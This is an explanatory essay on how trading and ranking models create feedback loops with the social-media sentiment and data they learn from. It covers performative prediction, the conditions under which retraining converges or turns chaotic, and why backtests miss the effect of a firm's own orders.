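# Feedback loops between AI systems and the social sentiment they learn from

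## How an AI system can change the sentiment it learns from

Sentiment analysis automatically scores text for how favourable it is towards something, such as a share, a product or a politician. The score for a whole body of posts, news or reactions is a sentiment signal. Trading firms feed these signals into programs that buy and sell, and online platforms use similar signals, likes and ratings, to decide what to show. By acting on these signals, the systems can change the sentiment they later learn from. For example, a program that buys shares after favourable posts pushes the price up, people post about the rise, and those posts become part of the program's next input.

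In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, Hammond and colleagues (2025) define a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input. The cycle can amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. Their best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading programs reacted to one another. Later research concluded that the high-frequency programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both had a biology textbook on sale for $24 million. In both examples, the programs reacted directly to prices, not to sentiment. A loop through sentiment has more stages, some of them human, which makes it harder to observe.

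### From text to a number

The simplest scoring method uses a program to look for words from a list of positive and negative terms. The list has to suit the text. *Does social media information affect individual investor disposition effect?* (2026), a study of the Chinese investor platform Xueqiu, combined a list drawn from stock-forum posts with one for financial news, because the platform's users write forum posts and share news. It then counted the positive, negative and neutral posts from the accounts each investor followed in the three days before a trade.

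A trained classifier instead learns to reproduce the labels that people have given to example sentences. FinBERT, a widely used classifier for financial text, learned from about 5,000 sentences that ten master's students and three researchers had labeled by hand. For *Social contagion and asset prices*, Semenova and Winkler (2021) trained their own classifier on almost 5,000 posts from WallStreetBets, the Reddit forum behind the GameStop rally of January 2021. It agreed with the human label 70% of the time, so the signal was noisy even before anyone tried to influence it.

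Large language models can label sentiment with only an instruction. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model to act as a financial analyst and give a direction (bearish or bullish) and a magnitude between 0 and 1. The prompt also says that the user will buy or sell based on the answer. Wagner and Metzler, in the European Central Bank working paper *When the crowd speaks*, used ChatGPT-5.1 to label more than eight million Reddit posts. FinBERT had marked too many of them neutral, missing irony, slang and emojis. When Wagner and Metzler ran the language model ten more times on 73,669 of the posts, it repeated its original sentiment label in 88.9% of comparisons and swapped positive for negative in only about 0.5%. Running a large model on every text is expensive, so some researchers use it to label a sample and then train a small classifier on those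 labels. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) used this method to label 4.57 million news articles, with 95% fidelity to the larger model.

*FinMarBa* (Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues, 2025) labels headlines by how the market reacts to them. It starts with a headline about a company's widening net loss, which human readers had marked negative, but the share price rose the next day. For each asset a headline concerns, the method ranks the next day's price change against the previous five years of daily changes. A change above the 60th percentile makes the headline positive, one below the 30th makes it negative, and anything between is neutral. Of the 61,252 headlines, 42% were positive, 31% negative and 26% neutral. Lefort and colleagues attribute the surplus of positives to the stock market's long-run upward bias, but the thresholds alone would produce roughly 40%, 30% and 30%. This matters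 for a feedback loop because the "sentiment" label records only a price move, so anyone whose orders moved the price that day also influenced the label.

### One post, once round the loop

Wagner and Metzler illustrate their data with a WallStreetBets post from January 2021 that asks "Is $SNDL gonna go to the moon???" SNDL is the ticker of a cannabis company. The post has a score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 1,256 and 358 comments. Their index weights each post by ln(1 + score) + ln(1 + comments), so if the model labels this one positive, it adds about 13 to the day's total for positive posts. A positive post with a single upvote and no comments would add 0.7. The index totals the day's negative posts in the same way, calculates how far each total is from its own average over the past year, and subtracts the result for negative posts from the result for positive posts.

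So the post raises the signal slightly. Suppose a sentiment trader, meaning a person or program that buys when the signal is positive and sells when it is negative, sees this and buys. The order uses up the cheapest shares on offer, so the next buyer pays slightly more. This change is the order's price impact. People see the price rise and write about it, and the model scores what they write, which starts the second round.

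The evidence for this loop covers each link separately. For the link from signal to price, Wagner and Metzler found that a one-unit rise in their index was associated with an S&P 500 about 0.02 standard deviations higher the next day. The effect was 3.4 times as large when the market was falling from a peak as at other times. These effects are small, and the index had no effect on total trading volume, which fits poorly with the idea that posts lead to trading orders.

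The link from price back to posts looks firmer. Semenova and Winkler found that a price rise makes later posts about the share more bullish, and that users also adopt one another's views. When the odds of a user's peers being bullish double, the user's own odds rise by 19% on average. The University of Toronto's *Study explores how social media can yield signals on financial markets* describes work by the economist Runjing Lu and co-authors, who found that market returns rise before days of high sentiment and reverse over the following 20 days. We would expect this pattern if much of the positive sentiment were a response to gains already made.

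### Four routes back and three places to arrive

A system's output can return as its input in four ways, which include moving a price and adding posts of its own. Researchers who want to measure human mood try to exclude machine posts. In *Wisdom or Whims?*, a study of the investor platform StockTwits, Chen, Peng and Zhou (2024) dropped every account that had posted more than 1,000 messages in a day, along with messages from outside services that algorithms had probably written. Semenova and Winkler ended their sample in July 2020 partly because the forum had fewer bots before the GameStop affair. A trading system without such filters would count machine posts as human opinion.

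Third, an AI system can change the style of the text it learns from. *Predicting stock prices with ChatGPT-annotated Reddit sentiment* (2025) found that GameStop's share price predicted the number of emojis in Reddit posts about the company. This matters when the scorer is a model like FinBERT, which handles emojis badly. People may also choose their wording because they know software will score it, as companies do in their reports.

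Finally, a system can change what people see. Reddit's ranking program moves posts up as they gain upvotes and down as they age, so visitors first see recent posts that are already popular. Wagner and Metzler weight posts by upvotes, so a change in the ranking could shift their index even if no one changed their opinion or wrote anything new. In their data, however, the weighted and unweighted versions of the index moved closely together.

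Whichever route the output takes, it can end up in training data, test data or live input. Under the *FinMarBa* rule, it can enter training data if a fund's program buys after a certain kind of headline and its orders lift the price. The next model then learns that such headlines are positive, partly because the earlier program bought. Many of the headlines also report price moves (such as crude oil falling 1.3%), so prices enter the data as both text and labels. Retraining on data that an earlier version helped to shape is a case of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it predicts.

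Developers check a model on test data before they use it. If similar programs were already trading during the period the data covers, the data includes their orders, and the new model scores better for predicting them. Wagner and Metzler describe a subtler problem with an index that weights posts by their final upvotes. Readers can upvote a post days after it appeared, when they know that the price moved as the post predicted, so the index includes some information from after the post's publication. Wagner and Metzler repeated their main test without the upvote weights, and the result held.

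Live input is the data a trained model reads while in use. It can create a feedback loop without any retraining. For example, a fixed model that scores posts every morning is in a loop if today's posts discuss the price that its trades moved yesterday. This kind of loop can repeat daily or faster, while a loop through training data repeats once per retraining.

### Gain and fixed points

How a loop behaves depends mostly on one quantity. Put the sentiment signal on a scale from −1 (as unfavourable as possible) to +1, and let each round follow the rule

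next sentiment = 0.2 + *g* × present sentiment.

The 0.2 stands for a steady supply of mildly good news from outside. The gain, *g*, is how much a one-unit change in the signal changes its value in the next round. A positive gain reinforces the change, and a negative gain opposes it. If the signal starts at zero and cannot go past the ends of the scale, it follows a different path for each of three gains.

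| Round | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 1.2 | *g* = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.47 |

With a gain of 0.5, the signal settles at 0.4. This is a fixed point, a state that the loop reproduces unchanged, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. For a gain of *g*, the fixed point is 0.2 / (1 − *g*), and each round multiplies the signal's distance from that point by *g*, so here the distance halves every round. The loop is stable, but it doubles the effect of the news, which would have held the signal at 0.2 without feedback.

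With a gain of 1.2, the signal's distance from the fixed point grows by a fifth each round. The fixed point still exists, at the bottom of the scale, but a signal that starts anywhere above it moves away from it. The signal reaches the upper limit in the fourth round. With a gain of −1.2, the fixed point is at about 0.09. The signal overshoots it to the other side by a wider margin each round until it reaches +1 in round 13, and from then on it jumps between the two ends of the scale.

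Drift is movement that continues in one direction from round to round although nothing outside the loop has changed. At a gain of 0.5, it dies out near 0.4; at 1.2, it continues until it reaches the end of the scale. Instability means that small departures from the fixed point grow, which happens under this rule whenever the gain is above 1 or below −1. A negative gain can therefore still make the loop unstable, as it does at −1.2, although a gain of −0.5 damps it.

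The gain of a real feedback loop varies. Wagner and Metzler measured a stronger link in falling markets, which suggests that a loop could settle in quiet months and behave quite differently in a crash. In Semenova and Winkler's model of social investing, too, stability depends on how strongly investors follow price trends and how strongly they follow one another, and some combinations produce cycles.

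### Sentiment and trading in Europe

Whether the feedback amplifies or dampens sentiment depends on what people do when sentiment is positive. In October 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published evidence on this from retail investors, private individuals who trade for themselves. *Social media sentiment and retail trading behaviour* (2026) found that they realise gains and sell more than they buy when sentiment is positive. When opinions diverge, they realise losses and buy more than they sell. An earlier ESMA study, *Social media sentiment impact on EU equity prices* (2024), had linked social media to share returns over very short periods.

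A sentiment trader would buy when the mood is good, whereas retail investors who sell at that point weaken the loop. Their selling holds the price down, which leaves less of a rise for people to celebrate. As an invented example, suppose that programs buying on positive posts would by themselves give a loop a gain of 1.2, and that retail selling reduces it by 0.7. The gain is then 0.5, and a signal that would have risen to the top of the scale settles at 0.4. One damping link can therefore stabilize a loop even when all its other links amplify.

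It is unclear how general the damping is. The AMF, France's markets regulator, examined trades in the largest French shares between January and November 2024 and also found that retail investors sell when prices rise and buy when they fall. These investors responded to the number of posts on X, but apparently not to their tone. By contrast, in a later draft, *Wisdom or Whims?* (2025), Chen and colleagues found in American data that bullish messages on StockTwits go together with more retail buying.

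ESMA is cautious in places about cause. It reports a "significant relationship", writes that the pattern "may suggest" investors lock in profits early, and leaves the mechanisms to later work, though it also refers to social media's "influence" on behaviour in its summary. Cheerful posts may prompt people to sell, or a price rise may come first and produce the cheerful posts, the profits, and the wish to cash them in. In the second case the posts don't affect trading, so the link from sentiment to trading has zero gain. The relationship also doesn't show who bought the shares that retail investors sold, or whether any of the buyers were programs reading the same posts.

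To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need variation in posts that the price did not cause. Semenova and Winkler looked for it by using what a user's peers had written before the latest price moves to predict what those peers would write next. *From Memes to Markets* (De Giorgi, Hirt and Schüttler, 2026) controls for many other influences and concludes that attention on WallStreetBets causes more people to hold a share on the trading app Robinhood. However, it estimates the effect of how much people talk about a share, not the effect of that talk turning from negative to positive.

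## When retraining settles and when it becomes chaotic

Machine learning usually assumes that the data stay the same whichever model a developer deploys. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper describes such effects with a distribution map, which takes a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and returns the data that people would generate if a developer deployed that model. The developer doesn't know the map and can observe it only by deploying a model and collecting the resulting data.

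Retraining is a loop in which the developer deploys a model, collects the data it produces, fits the best model to those data, and deploys that one. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower deployment risk, which is a model's expected error on the data it produces when deployed. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ, and the same arithmetic applies to a model that forecasts share prices.

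Suppose a share rises on 70% of days after favourable posts and on 30% after unfavourable ones. A model learns this and forecasts a 70% chance of a rise after favourable posts. Traders act on the forecast, and their trades raise the true chance by a quarter of a point for every point the forecast is above 50%. The share now rises on 75% of such days. Retraining gives a forecast of 75%, which produces 76.25%, and the sequence settles at 76.7%. The model is then stable, because its forecast matches the true chance and retraining no longer changes it. The optimal model, which has the lowest expected squared error, forecasts 90%. The true chance is then only 80%, but the error is 0.170, against 0.179 for the stable model, because the share has become more predictable. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, which fits a model to the data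 as they are, from steering, which changes the data to make them easier to predict.

As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered that at least one forecast must come true, as long as the outcome doesn't jump when the forecast changes slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal somewhere on the scale. This proves that such a forecast exists, but not that retraining will find it.

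### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. How weak depends on the loss, the formula that scores a model's error on each example, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Their theorem expresses this condition using three numbers.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters of two models are one unit apart, their data distributions can differ by at most ε. This difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance you would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.

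The strong convexity, γ, is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the parameters change. When γ is high, the loss is shaped like a steep-sided bowl, and its one lowest point is the best model. When γ is zero, the loss may have a flat bottom or slope down to the edge of the allowed parameter range. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when either a data point or the parameters move by one unit.

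If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

To see why, deploy two models a distance *D* apart. Their data differ by at most ε*D*, so the slopes of the two bowls differ by at most βε*D* at any given point. The slope is zero at the bottom of one bowl, so the other bowl's slope there is at most βε*D*. But that slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from its bottom, so the two bottoms, which are the two retrained models, are at most (εβ/γ)*D* apart. Retraining therefore multiplies the gap by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, repeated retraining brings all starting models to the same point.

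The ratio εβ/γ is thus an upper limit on the size of the loop's gain, whether the gain is positive or negative. It also sets how fast retraining settles. At a ratio of 0.5, seven rounds of retraining remove 99% of the distance to the stable model. At 0.9, this can take 44 rounds, or almost four years for a firm that retrains monthly.

The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited data in every round and that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. Sentiment probably breaks the second assumption, since people remember last month's rally. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which the neural networks behind modern sentiment models don't have. For such systems, developers can use the theorem to identify what matters, but not to guarantee that retraining will settle.

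### Past the threshold

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. In their simplest example, the model forecasts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 if it is lower. A forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 0, so the next model forecasts 0, which produces an outcome of 1, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable model exists, because the outcome jumps at one half and never equals the forecast.

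Such jumps are common in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which offered help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. A trading program that buys only when its sentiment score passes a cutoff causes the same kind of jump in prices, though many programs with different cutoffs would smooth it out.

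Retraining can settle even when the ratio is above 1. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that retrains a credit-scoring model while applicants adjust three of their ten recorded characteristics to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could adjust a little and diverged when they could adjust a lot. Only the setting with the least adjustment met the theorem's condition, so retraining also settled in cases where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

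When retraining doesn't find the stable model, there is probably no other procedure that can find it efficiently in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once the ratio is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem for which computer scientists expect no fast algorithm. This holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model. The difficulty comes from having many parameters. With a single parameter, as in the examples below, the fixed point is easy to find by hand.

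### Three models and a fourth

So far we have considered one developer retraining one model. In a market, many firms fit models to the same prices, and each firm's data include the effects of all the other firms' models.

Take *n* equal models that predict how much a share will rise tomorrow, in percent, after a piece of good news. Left alone, the share would rise by *m* = 1. But the firms buy today on their predictions, which uses up part of tomorrow's rise, so the outcome has a mean of

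*m* − λ × (sum of the predictions).

Let λ be 0.3 and let every firm retrain fully each round, so that its next prediction equals the latest mean outcome. Since all the firms fit the same data, they agree after one round, and from then on

next prediction = 1 − 0.3*n* × present prediction.

With *n* identical models, the gain is −0.3*n*. With three models it is −0.9, and the predictions settle at 1/1.9, or about 0.53. When a fourth firm joins with the same model, the gain becomes −1.2. The fixed point shifts to 0.45, but retraining now moves the predictions away from it.

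| Round | Three models, full retraining | Four models, full retraining | Four models, moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The three models' swings shrink, even though they start far from their fixed point. When there are four models, they start close to their fixed point but their swings widen, until in round 11 they predict a fall after good news. None of the original three firms has changed its model or method. If any of them had tested its own model for feedback, it would have measured a gain of −0.3 and seen no danger.

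The last column shows a remedy, in which each firm moves only halfway from its old prediction to the newly fitted one. The rule becomes 0.5 − 0.1 × present prediction, so the gain is now −0.1. The fixed point is still 0.45, and the predictions reach it almost at once. In general, if firms move a fraction *s* of the way, the gain is 1 − *s*(1 + 0.3*n*), so for any fixed fraction, enough firms will destabilize the loop. Halfway steps keep it stable for up to nine firms. With ten, the gain is −1 and the swings never die out, and with eleven they grow.

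Real firms influence one another unequally. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, account for this with a table of how strongly, for each pair of models, one model's deployment can move the other's best fit. The table's spectral radius is the largest factor by which it can amplify a disturbance in the long run. If the spectral radius is below 1, retraining converges. For the equal models above, every entry is 0.3, so the spectral radius is 0.3*n* and passes 1 with the fourth model.

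Which models affect each other matters as much as how many there are. If 25 models form a ring in which each affects only the next, with strength 0.3, the spectral radius is 0.3 and the loop is stable. If all 25 affected one another at that strength, the spectral radius would be 7.5. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) gives an earlier condition that combines the strengths into one number. For the ring, that number is 1.5, so the condition doesn't guarantee stability.

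When the radius is above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems in which learners that see only their own data accumulate losses in proportion to time, whatever method they use. This holds only over a limited horizon, which shortens as the radius grows. These systems are worst cases. The table records the strength of each influence but not its direction, and the four firms above avoid this outcome by taking halfway steps, which works because their influence opposes their predictions.

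### From swings to chaos

The swings in the table would keep widening until they exceeded any price. In a real system something limits them, and the limit can make the behaviour more complicated. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied this for linear models, which predict an outcome as a weighted sum of features. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. As in the example of the firms, the outcome moves against the predictions, and each model has its own λ. The sum of the λs is the collective influence, *L*.

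Piliouras and Yu's models update their weights step by step instead of retraining fully. They use exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each weight by a factor and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The more an increase in a weight would add to the error, the smaller its factor. A learning rate sets how far the factors are from 1. Piliouras and Yu proved that for any given collective influence, under some technical conditions, the models converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough. With small steps, the weights follow an almost smooth path along which a certain measure of total error always falls.

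With two features and a fixed, common learning rate, the system shows Li–Yorke chaos once the models' collective influence passes a certain level. There is then an infinite set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate by at least some minimum distance. The system also has cycles of every length. Someone who knows the starting point only approximately can't predict where the models will be many rounds later, even though the rule contains no randomness. The influence can come from one powerful model or from many weak ones, so adding enough models produces chaos at any learning rate, however small.

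The theorem does not establish how common these starting points are, so in principle most paths could still end in a regular cycle. But the simulated paths look irregular too. In one simulation, the first feature has a weight of 0.7 at the stable point, and the model starts at 0.2 with a learning rate of 0.05 and a collective influence of 14. Applying the rule repeatedly gives weights of 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96. The paths remained irregular when Piliouras and Yu let the model estimate the error from noisy samples.

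This happens because the gain near the simulation's stable point is 1 − 4.2 × (learning rate) × (1 + *L*), or −2.15, so each retraining overshoots by more than twice the previous error. The weight must stay between 0 and 1, which limits the overshoot near the edges, and the weight returns to a slightly different place each time. With a learning rate of 0.01, the gain would be 0.37 and the weight would settle at 0.7 without oscillating.

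Piliouras and Yu model an outcome that falls when the predictions rise, as happens on a road that a navigation app has recommended. In many sentiment loops, the outcome instead rises with the prediction. For example, when trading programs forecast a good mood and buy, the price rises and the mood improves. Reversing the sign in their equation replaces 1 + *L* with 1 − *L*. If *L* is below 1, the model can still settle at 0.7. If *L* is above 1, the gain at 0.7 exceeds 1 for every learning rate, and the higher the weight is in one round, the higher it is in the next. The weight therefore can't reverse direction, which rules out cycles and chaos. A weight that starts below 0.7 falls to 0, and one that starts above 0.7 rises to 1.

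So adding models is dangerous here too, but it leads to lock-in at an extreme rather than chaos. Smaller steps slow this kind of runaway but don't stop it. If the four firms' buying had raised tomorrow's price instead of using up the rise, the feedback gain would have been +1.2, and halfway steps would have reduced it only to +1.1.

Actual markets mix the two directions, since the European retail investors who sell when sentiment is positive trade against the programs that buy. Posts may also reflect a price rise only after a delay. Either the opposing trades or the delay can bring back swings, so chaos in a sentiment loop remains possible, but Piliouras and Yu's theorem doesn't show that it happens.

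### What online algorithms guarantee

In the main result of their November 2026 paper, Farina and Perdomo proved that learners always reach performative stability if each uses an online algorithm, meaning one that updates the model as data arrive, with sublinear regret. Regret is the learner's total error minus the total error of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. It is sublinear if the average regret per round shrinks to zero. The result holds for any number of learners and any distribution map, including ones that jump, so it seems at first to contradict the chaos theorem.

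But the stable result is a mixture of models. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds a developer keeps all 1,000 models and picks one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average error on the data the mixture produces. This is almost the definition of low regret, so the proof needs only one more step, which shows that chance differences between the sampled data and their expected values average out.

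Even in the example with no stable model, a mixture of models can be stable in the limit, and optimal too. This happens if the developer fits each new model to all past outcomes and not just the latest one. The forecasts are then averages of zeros and ones, and they approach one half.

Fitting to all past data also shrinks the steps. After 100 rounds, one more round makes up only about 1% of the data, so the model moves about 1% of the way to the latest outcome. The four firms would settle under this method, as would any number of firms, because the steps eventually become small enough. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each example, also uses steps that shrink over time. The chaos Piliouras and Yu found requires a constant learning rate.

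The chaotic simulation shows how the two results fit together. Over many rounds, the average weight on the first feature approaches 0.7, and the first seven values already average 0.69. A developer who looked only at the average would wrongly think that the model had converged. On the same data, a fixed model with a weight of 0.7 would have had a lower error in every round, so the regret keeps growing in proportion to time and the theorem doesn't apply.

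The outcome can also swing widely under a stable mixture. Suppose the outcome copies the forecast. Half the time, a developer deploys a model that always forecasts 0, and the other half, one that always forecasts 1. This mixture has no error, so it is stable, but the outcome swings as widely as it can. Farina and Perdomo write that their result explains why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. It does explain why developers can stop finding better models in their data, but it doesn't rule out these swings, which investors would care about.

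*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), a companion paper, shows that if the ratio εβ/γ is at most 1, a developer can average the parameters of a suitable stable mixture to obtain one stable model. The paper also reduces the number of deployments needed, which matters because a large platform may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number still grows with the number of parameters, and the paper proves that this is unavoidable in the worst case. A few dozen deployments a year would then be far too few for a model with a million parameters.

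### Does retraining find the truth?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. He assumes that each outcome has two parts: a stable signal that no model influences, such as the quality of a video, and an effect of the model's prediction, equal to a coefficient *b* times that prediction. Retraining then has a gain of *b*, as in the linear examples above, and diverges if *b* is 1.2.

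Hardt's remedy is regularization, an extra penalty on large predictions that developers normally use to stop a model from memorizing noise. A penalty of size *d* reduces the gain to *b*/(1 + *d*), so a penalty of 0.5 lowers a gain of 1.2 to 0.8 and the loop settles. The resulting predictions equal the stable signal times a constant, so their size is wrong but they rank the videos correctly. If only the ranking matters, the developer can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed size after each round, which recovers the ranking however strong the positive feedback is. Even if clicks depend 90% on a video's position and 10% on its quality, the ranking eventually follows quality.

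In Hardt's model, extra regularization removes an equilibrium that is not worth keeping, although Anagnostides and colleagues had warned that it can remove meaningful ones. With a coefficient of 1.2 and no regularization penalty, the only performatively stable model is the stable signal multiplied by a negative number, so it ranks every video in reverse order.

Hardt also shows how to measure the gain from three successive models, by dividing the second change by the first. The four firms' predictions went from 0.526 to 0.368 to 0.558, so the changes are −0.158 and +0.189, and the gain is −1.2. A developer could measure this before the swings become large, but only if nothing else changed the data in the meantime, and in a market other things usually change it.

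The correct ranking depends on feedback being equally strong for every item, which seems unlikely for shares. Suppose a dull company's share has a stable signal of 1.0 and a feedback coefficient of 0.2, while a share popular on forums has a signal of 0.6 and a coefficient of 0.8. Without a penalty, retraining settles at the signal divided by one minus the coefficient, which is 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 for the dull share and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for the popular one. Hardt's formulas allow for this case, in which the loop converges but wrongly ranks the popular share first despite its weaker signal.

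### Stable but wrong

A stable model fits the data that its own deployment produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, in which nothing people hear challenges what they believe. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for a strongly convex loss that doesn't change too abruptly with the data, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most a constant times the sensitivity ε. The two are therefore close when feedback is weak but can be far apart when it is strong. Farina and Perdomo cite cases in which a stable model has the highest deployment risk of any model. In the reversed version of Piliouras and Yu's simulation, a model that puts all its weight on either one of the two features is stable. The starting point determines which of these models the developer ends up with, and either one will fit the data it produces.

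*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* adds that with several learners, a stable equilibrium can be a poor goal because each learner treats the data as fixed and ignores its own effect on the data. Even an optimal model minimizes only forecast error. Neither stability nor optimality measures what happens to the people whose behaviour the model predicts.

The bank from the beginning can end up with a stable model that harms both it and its borrowers. Suppose its applicants default 2% of the time at an interest rate of 5%, and 12% of the time at a rate of 12%, because the higher payments ruin some of them. The bank charges the higher rate whenever it predicts a default rate above 5%. A model that predicts 2% defaults is stable, and so is one that predicts 12%, because both predictions come true. If defaulters repay nothing, the bank earns about 2.9 on every 100 it lends under the first model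 and loses about 1.4 under the second. Under the second model, borrowers also pay more interest and default six times as often. While the bank charges 12%, it never sees how the same people would have repaid at 5%, so retraining on its own data won't lead it to lower the rate, however often it retrains.

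## Forecasts that lose accuracy when traders act on them

Before a trading firm risks money on a forecasting model, it normally runs a backtest, which compares the model's forecasts with past price movements. But the firm wasn't trading on those forecasts at the time, so the prices don't include the effect of its orders. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, calls the expected error under these conditions historical risk. Deployment risk is the expected error once traders act on the forecasts, and the feedback gap is the difference between the two risks.

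Schmitt proves that over a single period the gap is limited by how much the firm trades and how far each unit of trading shifts the outcome. A simple rule that directs a tenth of a market's orders can therefore have a large gap, while a huge neural network that manages a small account has almost none.

### Why past data cannot reveal the feedback

Schmitt's proof uses a market in which

next price change = signal + β × order + noise.

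The signal is the part of the change that is predictable from past data. The order is the amount the firm buys, and is negative if it sells. The feedback coefficient, β, is the effect of one unit of buying on the outcome.

The firm's order was always zero in the historical record, so β times the order was also zero, and the record contains only signal and noise. The record would be the same whether the firm's orders had no effect on the market or completely canceled the signal.

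After launch, the forecast's accuracy depends on β, the amount each unit the firm buys adds to the outcome. Suppose the signal has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, the model forecasts the signal perfectly, and the firm buys one unit per unit of signal. Its orders then add β × signal to the outcome, so the expected squared error is β² + 0.25. That is 0.25 if β is 0, and 1.25 if β is −1. Ten more years of records from before launch wouldn't help the firm tell which value is correct, because it placed no orders in those years either.

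Real records include orders from similar programs, but if those programs always bought in proportion to the signal, no statistical method can separate the signal's strength from the effect of their orders. If the price rose by 0.5 for each unit of signal, the signal may be weak and untraded, or it may be strong, with earlier orders having used up half of its effect. Schmitt compares this to the economist Charles Manski's reflection problem, in which observers can't tell just from the similar behaviour of a group's members whether they influence one another.

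### When the better forecast becomes the worse one

Feedback can also reverse the ranking of two models. Schmitt's example keeps the signal and noise variances used above and compares a full forecast, which equals the signal, with a cautious forecast, which equals a quarter of it. With no trading, the full forecast has an error of 0.25, all of it from noise. The cautious forecast also misses three quarters of the signal, which adds 0.75² and brings its error to 0.81. The full forecast would therefore score better in any backtest.

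Now let traders place orders in proportion to the forecast and to its adoption, α. The orders push the outcome against the forecast with a strength of 1.35, as when early buyers use up a coming rise. If the forecast is *c* times the signal, then

expected squared error = (*c* × (1 + 1.35α) − 1)² + 0.25.

| Adoption (α) | Error of the full forecast | Error of the cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
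| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 1.42 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

The ranking of the two forecasts reverses just above an adoption of 0.44. At 0.8, orders based on the full forecast more than use up the signal, so the price tends to fall slightly where the model forecast a rise. A model that always forecast no change would have a lower error, 1.25. The cautious forecast improves with adoption because orders based on it pull the outcome down towards it.

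When adoption is 0.8, the best forecast is 0.48 times the signal, and its only error is the noise. This forecast is also performatively stable, but firms that retrained fully each round would not reach it. The gain is −1.08, so their forecasts would swing around it more widely each round.

The reversal depends on assuming that orders scale with the forecast, so traders who use the cautious model also trade a quarter as much. If they kept the full forecast but placed the cautious model's smaller orders, the error would be 0.32, lower than in either case above. In this example, shrinking the orders works better than distorting the forecast, though one firm can't shrink its competitors' orders. The strength of 1.35 is also illustrative, not an estimate from any market.

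### Measuring the feedback with random orders

To measure β, a firm needs orders that don't depend on the signal. Suppose it tosses a coin each time and buys one extra unit on heads. The signal is the same on average for heads and tails, so the difference between the average outcomes is β. Schmitt proves that an ordinary regression on such data recovers a linear effect, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. A staggered launch or an outside event that happens to change the orders can serve the same purpose.

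This could be expensive, because price changes are noisy. Suppose a share's daily changes have a standard deviation of 2% and the extra order moves the price by 0.1%. The firm would need 6,400 trials, 3,200 of them with an extra order, to estimate that effect with a standard error half its size. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, consider costs of 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2% for buying a share and selling it again. At 0.1%, 3,200 orders of $100,000 each would cost $320,000.

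If the effect is linear, smaller orders would make the test more expensive. Halving the order halves the effect, so the firm needs four times as many trials at half the cost each, which doubles the total. Measuring the price a few minutes after each order would reduce the noise, but it would miss any effect that returns hours later through people's posts.

The result would also apply only to orders of about the tested size. As Schmitt notes, real price impact grows roughly with the square root of the order's size, so an order a hundred times larger moves the price about ten times as much. And the firm can randomize only its own orders, but its deployment risk also depends on others who trade on similar forecasts.

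### A news signal that faded

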